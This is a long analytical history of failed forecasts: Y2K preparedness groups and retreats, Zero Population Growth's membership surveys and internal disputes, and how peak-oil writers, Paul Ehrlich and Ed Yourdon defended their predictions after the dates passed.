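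The novelist Susan Wise Bauer argued in Christianity Today that nostalgia explained why a computer fault had so captured the imagination of Christians with no technical training. The websites of North and of Michael Hyatt, a Christian publishing executive who wrote two bestsellers on Y2K, led readers to sellers of kerosene lanterns, butter churns and a home-school curriculum with no book published after 1913. Bauer thought many evangelicals longed for an idealised nineteenth century and hoped the crash would bring it back. She called this a secular apocalypse, because people would enter the new age by buying the right goods, with little need for God.

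Bauer explained the forecast's appeal without claiming to refute it, and she explicitly declined to estimate the odds of a collapse. The same longing attracted nonreligious people, such as back-to-the-land readers of Countryside.

### A preparedness group in Dallas

In the late summer of 1998, a reporter from the Dallas Observer joined 22 people in the back room of a Denny's restaurant for the weekly lunch of the Dallas Area Y2K Community Preparedness Group. Four local Christians had founded the group to warn the public. It spread its warnings mainly over the internet, which many members expected to fail. One organiser asked the paper to call him "the Weatherman" because his co-workers had gossiped after earlier press coverage.

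The subject that Friday was living without mains electricity. A guest speaker, who would say only that he lived in a straw house two hours away, advised against propane because it leaks and petrol because it explodes. He joked that his listeners should rent a propane tank rather than buy one, since the company would be bankrupt before the lease ended. He had switched to diesel, which was cheaper and kept longer, and he warned that the fuel they had at the time of the collapse might have to last five years.

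Much of this was ordinary advice about storing fuel that could have been useful in a week-long blackout. But nothing in the speaker's knowledge of engines supported the five-year estimate.

A property appraiser named Kelly thought the group was wasting its time on electricity, which would only let people watch one another starve. He wanted to talk about food, water and security. He had become worried after reading Edward Yardeni, a bank economist who put the chance of a global recession at 70 per cent. Kelly went further than that forecast and expected riots. He and his wife had bought land in the mountains of Oklahoma, where they hoped only the man who drilled the well would know of their house. He also wondered whether Y2K was God's way of making people see that they had turned technology into an idol.

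After the meeting, a woman who had said nothing during it asked the speaker which solar panels to buy. She planned to spend about $2,000, and her relatives already thought she was crazy. She compared her stored food to car insurance, then told him she believed the end times were beginning. She had given both a practical and a religious reason for the same purchase, and a pollster who asked only about supplies would have missed the religious one.

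D/FW Prep 2000, another Y2K group, met in a nearby cafeteria on the third Friday of each month. Bill Wachel, a consultant, had started it in 1996 so that managers from local companies and public agencies could compare the faults they were finding. Its speakers came from Texas Instruments, American Airlines and the city government. Wachel expected annoyances and minor inconveniences, and thought it possible but not probable that much of the country's infrastructure would fail. Unlike the people at Denny's, who could only prepare for the effects of the faults, his members could do something about the faults themselves.

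### Neighbours and armed retreats

Preparers disagreed about whether other people would be a help or a threat. In Harrison, Arkansas, a farm town of fewer than 12,000 people, up to 100 residents came to twice-monthly meetings of a group called Y2K Watch. At least 700 people attended a public meeting in August 1998 with staff from a utility, a bank, a hospital and the phone company. The former mayor who organised it wanted to start a conversation about economic self-sufficiency.

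Seattle Weekly reported that Robert Andrews, formerly a pastor near Seattle, moved with his own family and a dozen others from his church to a 100-acre farm near Colville in eastern Washington. He expected city dwellers to riot when the shops emptied and welfare cheques stopped. He became wary of publicity because people who had not prepared might read about the farm and turn up. He told a convention of a small conservative party that he wanted to survive 2000 and "be ready to govern". A preparer in Oregon wrote in an online chat that anyone who made trouble in his neighbourhood would not leave standing up.

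People who retreat to a hidden farm have few others to call on if someone falls ill or the well fails, and if the farm becomes known, it may attract the visitors they fear. Although Yardeni took the risk of recession seriously, he advised people to stay home and work with their neighbours, and warned that the hills would be crowded. Leon Kappelman, a Texas professor who helped lead a national group of programmers repairing the Y2K fault, called those who fled cowards for not staying to fight it.

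Some planned villages fell between the two approaches. Russ Voorhees wanted to sell half-acre plots to 500 families on 1,000 acres in South Dakota, with a shared farm and a satellite link so residents could keep their jobs. He was still waiting for permits in May 1998. Most inquiries came from engineers, programmers and other technology workers. Doug Stephenson, who had spent 25 years at the Farm, a surviving commune in Tennessee, doubted that communities founded on paranoia would last. He also thought the newcomers had no idea how much work the life involved.

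Nobody knows how many armed retreats there were. Turner had heard of about a dozen villages, most of them secretive, and North advised people to avoid any group a reporter had heard of. Journalists therefore mainly met people who were willing to talk, and may have missed the most hostile preparers.

For *Millennialism and Y2K Cultures*, Patterson (2001) gathered about 35 short responses, mostly around a small town south of Ottawa that had recently come through a severe ice storm. Some rural people told him they would be ready for Y2K because they got ready for every winter. The sample was small and informal, but their answers suggest that having supplies at home reveals little about a person's beliefs.

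### The trade in supplies

Bruce and Phyllis Hopkins sold dried food from their house in Mesquite, near Dallas. They started when conservative talk radio made them nervous about the state of the country, and they used to consider $1,500 in sales a good month. By August 1998, four years after starting, they expected to sell $250,000 worth in one month, mostly to conservative Christians. At his 10 per cent commission, Bruce would have earned about $25,000, nearly as much as his old factory job had paid in a year.

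Supplies could be expensive. The Hopkinses charged $3,000 for a year's food for a family of four. Hyatt's company charged $3,395 plus shipping, and he urged even households of two who expected only a few weeks of trouble to buy the full package. Bauer also found a water filter at $300 and a set of seeds at $185. North charged $225 for a two-year subscription to his newsletter. Although he expected the economy to collapse, he offered new subscribers a report on 15 stocks that would benefit from the crisis.

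In *The Coming of the New Millennium*, Pierard complained that several evangelical authors had become millionaires from sensational predictions. Their sales gave them a reason to keep raising the alarm, but profit does not prove that a seller is insincere. The Hopkinses had been storing and selling food before they worried about Y2K, and Turner, who sold domes, had also stocked her own farm.

Other sellers taught people to prepare gradually. Karen Anderson, a homemaker near Dallas, had more than 1,000 subscribers to an online advice column for women worried about Y2K. She told them to buy a little extra on each shopping trip so they would hardly notice the expense. She also belonged to a group of four couples who met monthly to learn skills such as rolling oats and preserving fruit.

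### After 1 January 2000

Many Christians who had treated Y2K as part of prophecy still believed the prophecy after the date passed. Cowan (2003), in *Confronting the Failed Failure*, studied dispensationalists, who divide history into eras ordained by God and expect the present one to end in a foretold sequence of events. Some now denied that Y2K had ever been a problem, while others declared that it had happened exactly as predicted. The central beliefs survived in every type of response Cowan identified, and believers could still look for signs of the end in some later crisis.

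Reporters and scholars left a much poorer record of what happened to the local groups, websites and stockpiles. Reporters had visited the preparers because a deadline was coming, and had little reason to return once it had passed. The groups most likely to have dissolved were those with no purpose apart from Y2K, such as the lunch meetings in Dallas. Readers can follow Yourdon and North through their later writings, but hardly anyone kept track of the people who had listened to them.

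Interviews from before 2000 suggest that the people most likely to keep preparing after Y2K passed quietly were those who had other reasons to do so. Kelly and his wife had wanted to live somewhere remote anyway, and Y2K only made them move sooner. A customer of the Hopkinses in Arizona said much the same about her plan to raise animals and grow her own food. Shekhina Canyon, who was organising a shared settlement in eastern Washington, was already worried about changing weather and earthquakes.

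Much of what they had bought would also keep. Anderson's husband had stored buckets of grain long before anyone in the family worried about computers. She had thought it very weird, but she told the Dallas Observer that the grain was still good after more than 21 years.

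## The records of Zero Population Growth

Reporters lost track of most Y2K preparers soon after January 1, 2000. Zero Population Growth (ZPG), which Ehrlich helped found in 1968, is easier to follow because it kept membership lists, printed newsletters and let sociologists survey its members. It still exists under the name Population Connection.

### Founding and growth

Richard Bowers, a Connecticut lawyer, suggested forming a group around Ehrlich's claim that the United States had a population problem of its own. The third founder, Charles Remington, was an entomologist at Yale. In SourceWatch's *Population Connection*, Remington recalls that they officially limited the group to the United States to avoid "gringoism", in which North Americans tell people elsewhere what to do. In an early recruiting leaflet, however, Zero Population Growth promised to bring about a stable population at home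 and "then in the rest of the world".

The sociologist Kingsley Davis had coined the group's name a year earlier. A country has zero population growth when births plus immigrants equal deaths plus emigrants, but most early members thought mainly about births.

From January 1970, Ehrlich promoted Zero Population Growth and his book on the *Tonight Show*, according to *Malthus at the Movies* (Olszynko-Gryn and Ellis, 2018). The first Earth Day followed in April. Students across the country held teach-ins (open lectures and debates) on the environment, where speakers repeatedly told them that nothing would improve until the population stopped growing. Every major environmental organisation added population control to its goals, according to EBSCO.

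ZPG had 36,000 members by May 1971, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Zero population growth*. Olszynko-Gryn and Ellis, citing Derek Hoff's history *The State and the Stork*, give 35,000 members in more than 400 chapters for that year. Tillock, in the 1976 doctoral thesis *Group Size and Contributions to Collective Action*, puts the peak at 37,000, also in 1971.

ZPG could grow quickly because it required very little of new chapters. Any ten members could apply to form one, and the national office almost always approved. The office sent each chapter a share of its members' dues but had no power over the chapter's officers or policies. Students paid $8 a year, about half the ordinary rate. A chapter lasted only as long as somebody organised meetings, so campus chapters were vulnerable when their organisers graduated.

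### The two-child pledge and campus campaigns

ZPG asked couples to stop at two children. Its slogans included "Stop Heir Pollution" and "Make Love, Not Babies". In 1969 Stephanie Mills, a student speaker at her college graduation in California, announced that she would have no children at all. Ehrlich, who had one daughter, spoke openly about his vasectomy.

Members also lobbied for contraception and legal abortion. The newsletter *Population Politics* described bills before Congress so that readers could write to their representatives. Another, the *ZPG National Reporter*, gave advice on publicity. In September 1971 it carried advice on promoting *Voyages*, a collection of science fiction about overpopulation that ZPG had edited. Members were to make sure shops displayed the book, get a review published and, "for the brazen", forge the editor's signature in copies. In February 1972 Ellen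 Peck, who campaigned for the right to stay childless, rewrote a television advertisement for nappies. In her version a girl introduces herself as president of her local ZPG chapter and says she hopes viewers will have no more than two children.

The newsletters are good evidence of what the editors wanted members to do, but much weaker evidence that anyone did it. They can't show how many people kept the pledge.

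Even if everyone had kept it, the direct effect would have been small. American women had about 3.7 million babies in 1970 and 3.1 million in 1973. If each of ZPG's 37,000 members had had one child fewer, the total reduction, spread over many years, would have been about a sixteenth of that drop. ZPG may have influenced far more people through the press. Resources' *about growth*, written around 1971, remarked that the initials had edged into the language. But women were also marrying later and using the pill, and they had reasons for both that were unrelated to famine.

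### Who the members were

Larry Barnett surveyed ZPG members in September 1970 and April 1971, and published the second set of results as *Zero Population Growth, Inc* (Barnett, 1974). Almost half the members were students, according to Tillock's summary of both surveys. They were better educated and better paid than other Americans, less likely to be Catholic, and more likely to be Jewish or have no religion. Forty-three per cent belonged to another environmental organisation.

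In 1975 Tillock mailed questionnaires to a random sample of officers and ordinary members. She sampled a larger share of the officers, then weighted the answers to match the whole membership.

| | 1970–71 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 35,000 to 37,000 | 11,524 |
| Chapters | More than 400 | 64 active |
| Age | Mostly under 40 | 48% aged 40 or over |
| Active locally | 5 to 10% active in chapters | 6% attended meetings |

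The chapter figures may exaggerate the decline, since some of the 400 chapters were probably inactive. The change in members' ages is better evidence of decline. Only 4 per cent of members were under 25 in 1975, so ZPG had largely stopped recruiting students. Two-thirds of members were now professionals or managers, and 46 per cent had a graduate degree. More than a fifth of all memberships were in California, and only twelve were in Mississippi.

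About 27 per cent of the members had three or more children, including adopted children and stepchildren. Many of these members were old enough to have completed their families before ZPG existed, so the figure doesn't mean that they had broken the pledge.

Few members did much besides paying their dues.

| What members had done for ZPG | Share in 1975 |
|---|---|
| Written letters or sent out information | 40% |
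| Given money beyond their dues | 35% |
| Worked for candidates or ballot measures | 17% |
| Given speeches, joined panels or attended hearings | 9% |
| Attended meetings | 6% |

ZPG's lists overstated the strength of its chapters. Headquarters assigned people to chapters by postcode, which put 6,625 memberships in active chapters, but only about half of the respondents who lived near a chapter considered themselves members of it. A historian who relied on the lists would count as local activists thousands of people who had no involvement in a chapter.

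Tillock also asked why people belonged. She was testing a theory by the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that people in a large group have little reason to contribute unless they receive something that outsiders don't. When she offered a list of reasons, more than 87 per cent chose one about the public benefit of stopping population growth. But when she asked what they gained, in their own words, the most common answer was information. One woman, who lived far from any chapter, used ZPG's material in her lectures and sometimes felt like "a one-woman ZPG chapter". Another member thought belonging was "better than doing nothing", and about 6 per cent said they gained nothing.

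Tillock concluded that Olson's theory did not fit ZPG well. She was probably right that most members were not weighing what they would personally gain, although people like to give public-spirited reasons for what they do, and it is easy to pick such reasons from a printed list.

### Black, feminist and Catholic objections

Fewer than 1 per cent of the members in Barnett's surveys belonged to a minority group, so the call for fewer births came almost entirely from prosperous white people. Some Black activists called birth control programmes genocide. Doctors and officials in several states had sterilised Black women without proper consent, which gave the suspicion a basis. But some Black politicians wanted wider access to contraception, and Shirley Chisholm, the first Black woman in Congress, dismissed the charge of genocide as male rhetoric.

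Feminists supported much of what ZPG lobbied for, including legal abortion, but often to secure women's rights rather than to reduce the population. A woman with a right to contraception is also free to have four children, which would conflict with ZPG's aim.

The Catholic Church opposed both contraception and abortion, and Pope Paul VI reaffirmed the ban on artificial contraception in the year ZPG began. ZPG kept its position on abortion, although Tillock noted that it put off people who would otherwise have supported limits on population growth.

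ZPG answered such objections partly in a statement of goals that Tillock reprinted. The group promised to end US population growth by 1990 through "voluntary means" and called for complete equality of opportunity between the sexes. It also said that none of its goals could be justified unless everyone had an adequate income, health care and education.

Most members agreed that the government should not limit family size, but they were less united about financial pressure. About half of those in Barnett's surveys favoured tax changes that would penalise larger families. In 1975 Tillock asked whether parents of three or more children should pay fees at public schools, on a scale from 1 for strong agreement to 5 for strong disagreement. The average answer was 2.7, slightly in favour. Such fees would have hurt poor families most, so critics had reason to doubt how voluntary the programme would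 remain.

The 1972 film *Z.P.G.* made the problem worse by depicting a state that punished childbirth with death. The organisation publicly fought the film, which used its name. Ehrlich spent much of his career answering accusations of coercion. According to *Population Connection's statement on Paul Ehrlich's passing* (Nater, 2026), Ehrlich argued that early voluntary action would spare people the harsher measures his book had discussed.

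### Success, irrelevance or graduation

American women were having about 2.5 children each in 1970. The average fell to 2.0 in 1972, below the replacement level of 2.1, and was under 1.8 by 1975. ZPG lost about two-thirds of its members over roughly the same period.

The members who left had not achieved their goal. The population was still growing because the large baby-boom generation was now having children, and births exceeded deaths by about 1.2 million in 1975. Tillock suspected, however, that many people took replacement-level fertility to mean that growth had stopped, and that this might discourage them from contributing.

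The members who remained understood this. When Tillock asked whether they agreed that the country had already achieved zero population growth, their answers averaged 4.4 on the same scale, where 5 meant strong disagreement. They also tended to disagree that they would leave if ZPG could succeed without them.

These answers come only from people who stayed. About 55 per cent of the members in 1975, or some 6,300 people, had joined by 1971. Even if all of them had been members at the peak, more than four in five of the 1971 members had left by 1975, and Tillock had no way of asking them why. She spoke to one former chapter chairman, who had resigned after a power struggle because he thought the winners had treated the defeated leaders shabbily. He still gave speeches on population and supported another group, but on ZPG's lists he would look the same as someone who had lost interest.

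Several other explanations fit the timing of ZPG's decline at least as well as victory does. Membership peaked in 1971, the year before fertility fell below replacement, and the wider environmental movement had also peaked by then. ZPG did not replace the student members who graduated. In January 1973 the Supreme Court legalized abortion nationwide, one of the group's main lobbying aims. Thomas Robertson's history, *The Malthusian Moment* (Rutgers University Press), dates the broader decline in concern about population from the mid-1970s.

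New members also kept joining. Nearly 38 per cent of those in the 1975 survey, or more than 4,000 people, had joined in 1973 or later, when news of the low birth rate was already public. Falling fertility clearly did not make ZPG seem irrelevant to everyone, but it probably made the cause less persuasive to students who had never expected to have large families.

### Immigration and John Tanton

As births fell, immigration accounted for a larger share of US population growth. John Tanton, a Michigan eye doctor who became ZPG's president in 1975, wanted the group to give immigration much more attention. The definition of zero growth supported his position, because a population with equal births and deaths still grows when more people move in than leave.

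The main argument against him was that moving from Mexico to Texas does not change the world's population. Restrictionists replied that a migrant will probably use more energy in Texas. That is a fair point about consumption, but acting on it would mean protecting the environment by keeping people poor elsewhere. Many in ZPG also feared that a campaign against immigration would attract racists and confirm Black critics' suspicions.

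ZPG's decision to limit itself to the United States had made this dispute more likely. The founders had wanted to avoid lecturing foreigners, but a group that aims to stabilise one country's population must decide what position to take on immigration.

The disagreement was more about priorities than principle. By 1975 ZPG favoured stricter control of legal and illegal immigration. Its members also leaned towards an intensive effort to deport everyone living in the country illegally, with an average answer of 2.3 on Tillock's scale. Tanton nevertheless failed to make immigration the group's main cause, and in 1979 he founded the Federation for American Immigration Reform. Fears about whom he might associate with proved justified. In a memo that became public in 1988, he asked whether the majority would peacefully give up power to a group that was simply more fertile.

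Don Mann also broke away from ZPG, which he thought too timid about population numbers, and founded Negative Population Growth in 1972. The group now wants a US population of 150 to 200 million and much lower immigration. In *Apocalypse Now!*, a critical review of Robertson's book, Rao argues that fear of population growth still shapes debates about immigration even though politicians have stopped talking about a population bomb.

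ZPG missed its target of ending US population growth by 1990. The population rose from 203 million in 1970 to 249 million in 1990. It was still increasing by at least 2.5 million a year in 1998, according to the Center for Immigration Studies' *Forsaking Fundamentals*. The centre, which favours lower immigration and began as an offshoot of Tanton's federation, treats this as evidence that environmentalists abandoned their principles. They did stop campaigning for a stable US population. But the birth rate, which most ZPG members had joined to reduce, had stayed at or below replacement for most of that time.

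### Population Connection

In May 2002 ZPG changed its name to Population Connection, dropping the numerical target. It still seeks a stable population, but now for the whole world, and it lobbies for US spending on family planning at home and abroad. Its income was about $14.9 million in 2021, which is a lot for a group whose movement faded half a century ago, although income is a poor guide to how many supporters do more than donate.

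Zero Population Growth, now called Population Connection, remains loyal to its founder, Paul Ehrlich. In its March 2026 tribute to him, the organization conceded that *The Population Bomb* had been wrong about agriculture, but credited the book with drawing attention to water shortages, pandemics and overconsumption. It then devoted its June magazine to him (Population Connection, 2026).

ZPG's teaching materials have outlasted its chapters. In 1972 the group helped make *World Population!*, a short animated film in which dots, each representing a million people, spread across a map. Schools could rent it for $3. Viewers have watched a later edition millions of times on YouTube, and the 2015 version has soundtracks in six languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin. The film has reached far more people than ever belonged to ZPG.

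## What forecasters wrote after the dates passed

After Ehrlich died, Population Connection praised him but conceded that he had been wrong about agriculture. He had spent decades answering that charge, and leading peak oil proponents and Y2K alarmists also later explained their failed forecasts. Earlier research on a religious group and on political experts suggests what to look for in these explanations.

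### The flying saucer group

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages, announced that a great flood would devastate North America on 21 December. She said flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, secretly joined the group with several paid observers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that Martin explained the missing flood with a new message that God had called it off because her group had spread so much light. Members who had refused most interviews now contacted the newspapers themselves.

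Festinger and his colleagues argued that people who have invested heavily in a belief, and who have fellow believers around them, will keep it after events prove it wrong and will try harder to win converts. A year later Festinger built on this idea in his general theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with the evidence and try to reduce that discomfort.

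Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's account was largely false. That account depended on the group recruiting little before the prophesied date and a lot afterwards. Yet Charles Laughead, a physician and one of Martin's main followers, had already published her prophecy in a magazine and announced a book of her teachings. Martin had tried to recruit high school students, which annoyed the police and parents. When she spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a cemetery salesman in early December, the psychologists treated it as part of a quiet period, but they cited a similar talk with an air force sergeant on 18 December as an example of energetic recruiting.

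Riecken also influenced what happened on the night itself. The group believed he had spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. He mocked Martin's first attempt to explain why no saucer had come, walked out, then returned and said his doubts were gone. She wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after this.

The group soon broke up. Martin went on teaching for decades, but she did not defend the flood prophecy in any of the 24 volumes of her later teachings. Kelly also cites studies of other failed prophecies. A Pentecostal group did not recruit harder after its date passed, a Baha'i group shrank, and Jehovah's Witnesses found it more difficult to win converts.

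Kelly makes a strong case about recruiting, but a weaker one about belief. Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and Laughead wondered whether their spirits had been lifted instead. Kelly calls this backing down, but people can also keep a prophecy by changing what it meant. The historian Aaron Gulyas said in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs, and that flaws in one study do not undo the theory of cognitive dissonance. Kelly counts only belief in the flood, since that was the prophecy that failed. It is also hard to decide which belief to count in the case of peak oil, because someone can give up a date for the peak and still expect oil to run short.

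### Experts and five replies

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 professional commentators on politics and economics, then asked them about the forecasts that had failed. He described their defences in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Some said that the conditions for the forecast had never been met, or that an unforeseeable shock had changed the outcome. Others said that the event had nearly happened or was still coming, that politics was too unpredictable for anyone to forecast, or that they had made "the right mistake" because it was better to be safe than sorry.

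Tetlock called experts who explained most things with one big idea "hedgehogs", and those who drew on many ideas "foxes". The hedgehogs forecast worse. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the hedgehogs still did worse after Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for their defences. Experts often said their own failed forecasts had nearly come true, but hardly any offered the same excuse to people whose forecasts they disagreed with.

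These defences and the explanations of Martin's group suggest five replies that a forecaster might give.

| Reply | What the forecaster claims | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong only on timing | The event is still coming | Ask for a new date and what would count as a second miss |
| Redefined event | It happened, properly understood | Compare the new wording with the original forecast |
| Averted by the warning | People acted and prevented it | Find out who acted, when, and what happened where nobody did |
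| Upset by an outside factor | Something unforeseeable intervened | See whether the forecaster knew of the factor beforehand |
| Admitted error | The forecast was wrong | See which beliefs and later forecasts change |

Any of these replies may be true, and forecasters often combine them.

### What peakists meant by the peak

When The Oil Drum announced its closure in 2013, several of its writers published farewells. Big Gav, in *A Farewell To The Oil Drum*, conceded that world oil production had not declined as many, perhaps all, peak oil writers had predicted ten years earlier. Those writers could still say that conventional oil or output per person had peaked, but he thought total supply and price were the figures that mattered.

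The conventional-oil defence works for some forecasters, such as Campbell and Laherrère, who had specified conventional oil in 1998 and so did not need to redefine their forecast. Forecasters who had predicted a fuel shortage could not use it, because refineries can make petrol from shale oil too. Output per person is a weaker defence because it had peaked in 1979, decades before most of these forecasts, and the world economy had grown a great deal since.

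Dave Summers, who co-founded The Oil Drum, described the danger in *To Forbes* (Resilience, 2013) as a point when oil production "at a reasonable price" could no longer keep up with demand. He blamed the site's closure on a faulty management decision and denied that the closure meant the peak was much delayed.

The date of the peak depends on what counts as a reasonable price. In another farewell, Resilience's *What The Oil Drum meant* (2013), Stuart Staniford put the price of oil at about $20 a barrel between 1950 and 1973, in 2011 dollars. It later settled at around $30 for two decades from the mid-1980s, then rose above $100. With a limit of $20, oil has been unreasonably expensive since 1973, but with a limit of $100, consumers could buy all they wanted at a reasonable price for most of the decade after Summers wrote. A forecaster who doesn't specify a price could therefore put the peak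 in almost any year.

Summers made one claim that readers could soon check. He expected that by the end of 2013 it would be clear that the excitement over US shale was largely unfounded. Instead, American oil output kept growing and passed its 1970 record within five years.

Greer preferred to talk about net energy, which is what remains after subtracting the energy people use to extract and process a fuel. If a field yields R units of energy for every unit spent on it, the share left over is

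net share = 1 − 1/R

With R at 20, 95 per cent of the energy is left for other uses. With R at 5, 80 per cent is left, so companies would have to produce 19 per cent more oil to deliver the same amount of useful energy. Oil production could therefore rise while the useful energy it delivers falls.

This is a reasonable point, and someone could make it a proper forecast by naming a year and deciding beforehand which uses of energy to count, such as making steel for drilling rigs. Greer did neither. He suggested putting net energy at the centre of a new publicity campaign because it resembles profit, which most people already understand.

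Shale did only delay the peak, but that doesn't support any particular date for it. Big Gav wrote that even a world made entirely of oil would hold a finite supply, which would be equally true whether the peak came in 2005 or 2205. Unconventional oil was also foreseeable, since Campbell and Laherrère had considered it and expected the industry to develop it too slowly. Big Gav thought peak oil analysts had focused on how much conventional oil was left to find and had given too little attention to unconventional oil, efficiency and alternatives.

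### Staniford and Greer on what went wrong

Staniford wrote for The Oil Drum from 2005 to 2008. In his farewell he compared forecasts from the two extremes of the debate with what had happened since. Optimists such as Daniel Yergin, of the consultancy CERA, had repeatedly forecast that production would grow again and prices would fall. At the other extreme, an Oil Drum contributor called Ace had forecast an immediate steep decline in output and oil at more than $200 a barrel by the end of 2012.

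Both had proved wrong by 2013. Staniford said that nobody, himself included, had predicted the previous eight years perfectly, and that the world had not yet passed peak oil. He judged that the moderates had come closest, but he did not quote a moderate forecast, so readers could not check one against the record as they could check Ace's.

He also made a new forecast that oil was unlikely to fall below $100 for any sustained period. Saudi Arabia needed about that much to balance its budget, he reasoned, and could cut output to defend the price. Little more than a year later, oil was below $100. Saudi Arabia decided not to cut output, and the price fell below $50 in January 2015.

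Yergin's forecast of more oil at lower prices came true several years late. Peakists who say they were wrong only about timing should excuse his error on the same grounds.

In his Resilience essay of December 2016, after this crash, Greer argued that most of the movement had not examined its assumption that geology would decide how fast people extracted the remaining conventional oil. He thought geology set an upper limit and prices determined how far below it production stayed. He put the second price spike in 2014 and 2015, when prices were mostly collapsing, but otherwise his explanation fits the record well.

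In 2013, Staniford saw that high prices were paying for oil from tight rock and tar sands, but he did not expect the extra supply to bring prices down. Greer had three more years of evidence, although he says he first wrote about the importance of economics in April 2007.

Greer acknowledged a mistake but attributed it to other people. He changed little in his own forecast and still believed the end of the industrial age would be an ugly mess whatever anyone did. He also blamed depletion for political turmoil and a sluggish world economy, a claim that would be hard to disprove because both have many other causes.

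### Peak oil organisations

Greer thought a movement could survive failed predictions, since economists and pundits who make bad forecasts often keep their jobs. He thought it did more damage to plan as though the forecast were about to come true. ASPO-USA, the American branch of the Association for the Study of Peak Oil and Gas, expected governments to take notice soon, so it opened a lobbying office in Washington with a paid director before it had secured long-term funding.

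By 2016 ASPO-USA appeared nearly defunct. Its Washington conferences, which members of Congress had attended, had stopped years earlier. An attempt to start a national conference in southern Pennsylvania ended after three years. The Post Carbon Institute survived, and Greer had heard that wealthy donors funded it. The institute still gave Heinberg a platform but had largely replaced peak oil with general environmentalism. Greer dismissed the US branch of Transition as stagnant.

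He was criticising groups that he thought had ignored his advice, so the closed conferences are better evidence than his opinion of their work. His argument also explains why a missed date hurt these groups so much. They had put too little effort into winning over the public because they expected events to do it for them.

### Ehrlich's defence

Ehrlich defended his forecast for longer than any of the peak oil forecasters. In *The Population Bomb Revisited*, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) argued that their book's basic message was "even more important today" than forty years earlier. They also thought the book had been too optimistic.

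The Ehrlichs also regretted including scenarios in the book, because critics had treated them as failed predictions. That defence holds for the three scenarios, but the forecast that hundreds of millions would starve was not in any of them. Paul Ehrlich stated it flatly on the opening page. Facts Fictions Forecasts' *Population Bomb* (2015) wrongly describes the mass starvation as one of the scenarios that Ehrlich had said were not predictions.

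Another passage shows that Ehrlich was judging what would happen as well as recommending caution. American Vision, a partisan site, quotes his advice about the pessimists, that "we should plan on the assumption that they are correct". Such advice can be sensible even when a disaster is unlikely, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. But Ehrlich also wrote in the same passage that most of the evidence so far supported the pessimists.

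In Publishers Weekly's *PW Talks with Paul and Anne Ehrlich*, Paul Ehrlich said that the Green Revolution had been more successful than he and Anne had expected. According to the book-swapping site PaperBackSwap, he conceded that he had overstated his case, but said famines had not been worse partly because birth rates had fallen, as *The Population Bomb* had urged.

Lower birth rates do not explain why the 1970s passed without famine on the scale Paul Ehrlich had predicted, because the population was still growing almost as fast as he had expected. They did make it easier to feed people later, although *The Population Bomb* was only one influence on birth rates.

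In 2009 Ehrlich suggested that between 200 million and 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968. Over about forty years, that averages 5 million to 7.5 million deaths a year, fewer than the at least ten million a year he had forecast in 1971 for the 1970s. Many people were already dying of hunger in 1968, and he had predicted that the world death rate would rise substantially. It fell instead, from 13 deaths a year per thousand people in 1965–74 to 10 in 1985–90.

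Norman Borlaug gave Ehrlich's supporters a better argument. When he accepted the 1970 Nobel Peace Prize for his work on wheat, he called the Green Revolution a "temporary success" that had given humanity "a breathing space". He thought it could provide enough food for three decades if countries carried it out fully, but people would also have to curb population growth.

Population growth slowed from about 2 per cent a year to about 1.3 per cent by 2000, and farmers went on raising yields after that. This doesn't show whether Borlaug would have been right if growth had continued at its old rate. But his warning doesn't vindicate Ehrlich's forecast, because Borlaug said new crops would give the world more time, whereas Ehrlich had predicted mass starvation in the 1970s regardless of any crash programmes.

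Stewart Brand, the creator of the *Whole Earth Catalog* and a former disciple of Ehrlich's, changed his mind. In the film described in Planetizen's *Whatever Happened to the Population Bomb?*, he said that urbanisation and escape from poverty had defused the population bomb. He also thought worries about population had become misanthropic.

In *Demography and Policy*, Ehrlich complained about a 2006 news article in *Science* reporting that the population bomb "wasn't". He thought most demographers paid too little attention to the damage that population and consumption were doing to the systems that support life on Earth.

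This was a different danger from famine, but he had not invented it to cover a failed forecast. In 1971 he and John Holdren had proposed the formula

I = P × A × T

where I is damage to the environment, P is population, A is affluence (consumption per person) and T allows for the effect of technology. In his obituary of Ehrlich, Dorling points out that A is total consumption divided by P, so P cancels and leaves only consumption and technology. He concludes that the damage has nothing to do with population numbers. The algebra is correct, but total consumption usually rises when there are more consumers. If the population doubles and everyone goes on consuming as much as before, so does total consumption.

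Ehrlich held to this view until he died on 13 March 2026. "Humanity is not sustainable," he told 60 Minutes in 2023, adding that giving everyone an American lifestyle would take five more Earths. Researchers can examine the calculation behind that number, but the claim has no date, so another decade without mass famine could not be evidence against it. Dorling notes that Ehrlich never expressed regret about the coercive policies his work encouraged.

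MAHB's *Tributes to Paul R. Ehrlich* (2026) includes a response by Elisabeth Robson titled "Paul Ehrlich was early, not wrong". Another admirer, Mike Hamilton, granted that Ehrlich had been wrong about some timelines and predictions but thought he was right about how a growing human enterprise affects a finite planet. Ehrlich founded MAHB, and the tributes come from people inclined to defend him. Hamilton's view is easier to accept than Robson's, because "early" implies that the famines he predicted for the 1970s are still coming, and Robson would need to say when to expect them.

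### Y2K after the deadline

The Y2K alarmists had much less room to reinterpret their forecasts, because everyone had agreed on the date and could see whether the power was still on. The computer scientist Peter Norvig quotes Ed Yourdon's March 1998 forecast that the US government as people knew it would "fail on 1/1/2000. Period." Yourdon softened this position in October 1999. Norvig had predicted only minor disruption.

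In *Jan 1, 2000 Assessment of the Y2K Situation*, Yourdon (2000) described waking to an inbox full of messages. Some people asked whether he was ready to admit that he had been wrong and that Y2K had always been a scam, while others thanked him for making them think. He acknowledged that the internet, electricity and telephone were working.

The next day he suggested that the trouble might come later. In a forum post preserved in *On This Day Pre-Y2K* (2000), he said that things might still get bad enough for some people to be eating their stored Spam and tuna later that year. He had some reason to say this, since some faults could take weeks to show up in monthly accounts, but by the end of the year it would be clear whether he was right.

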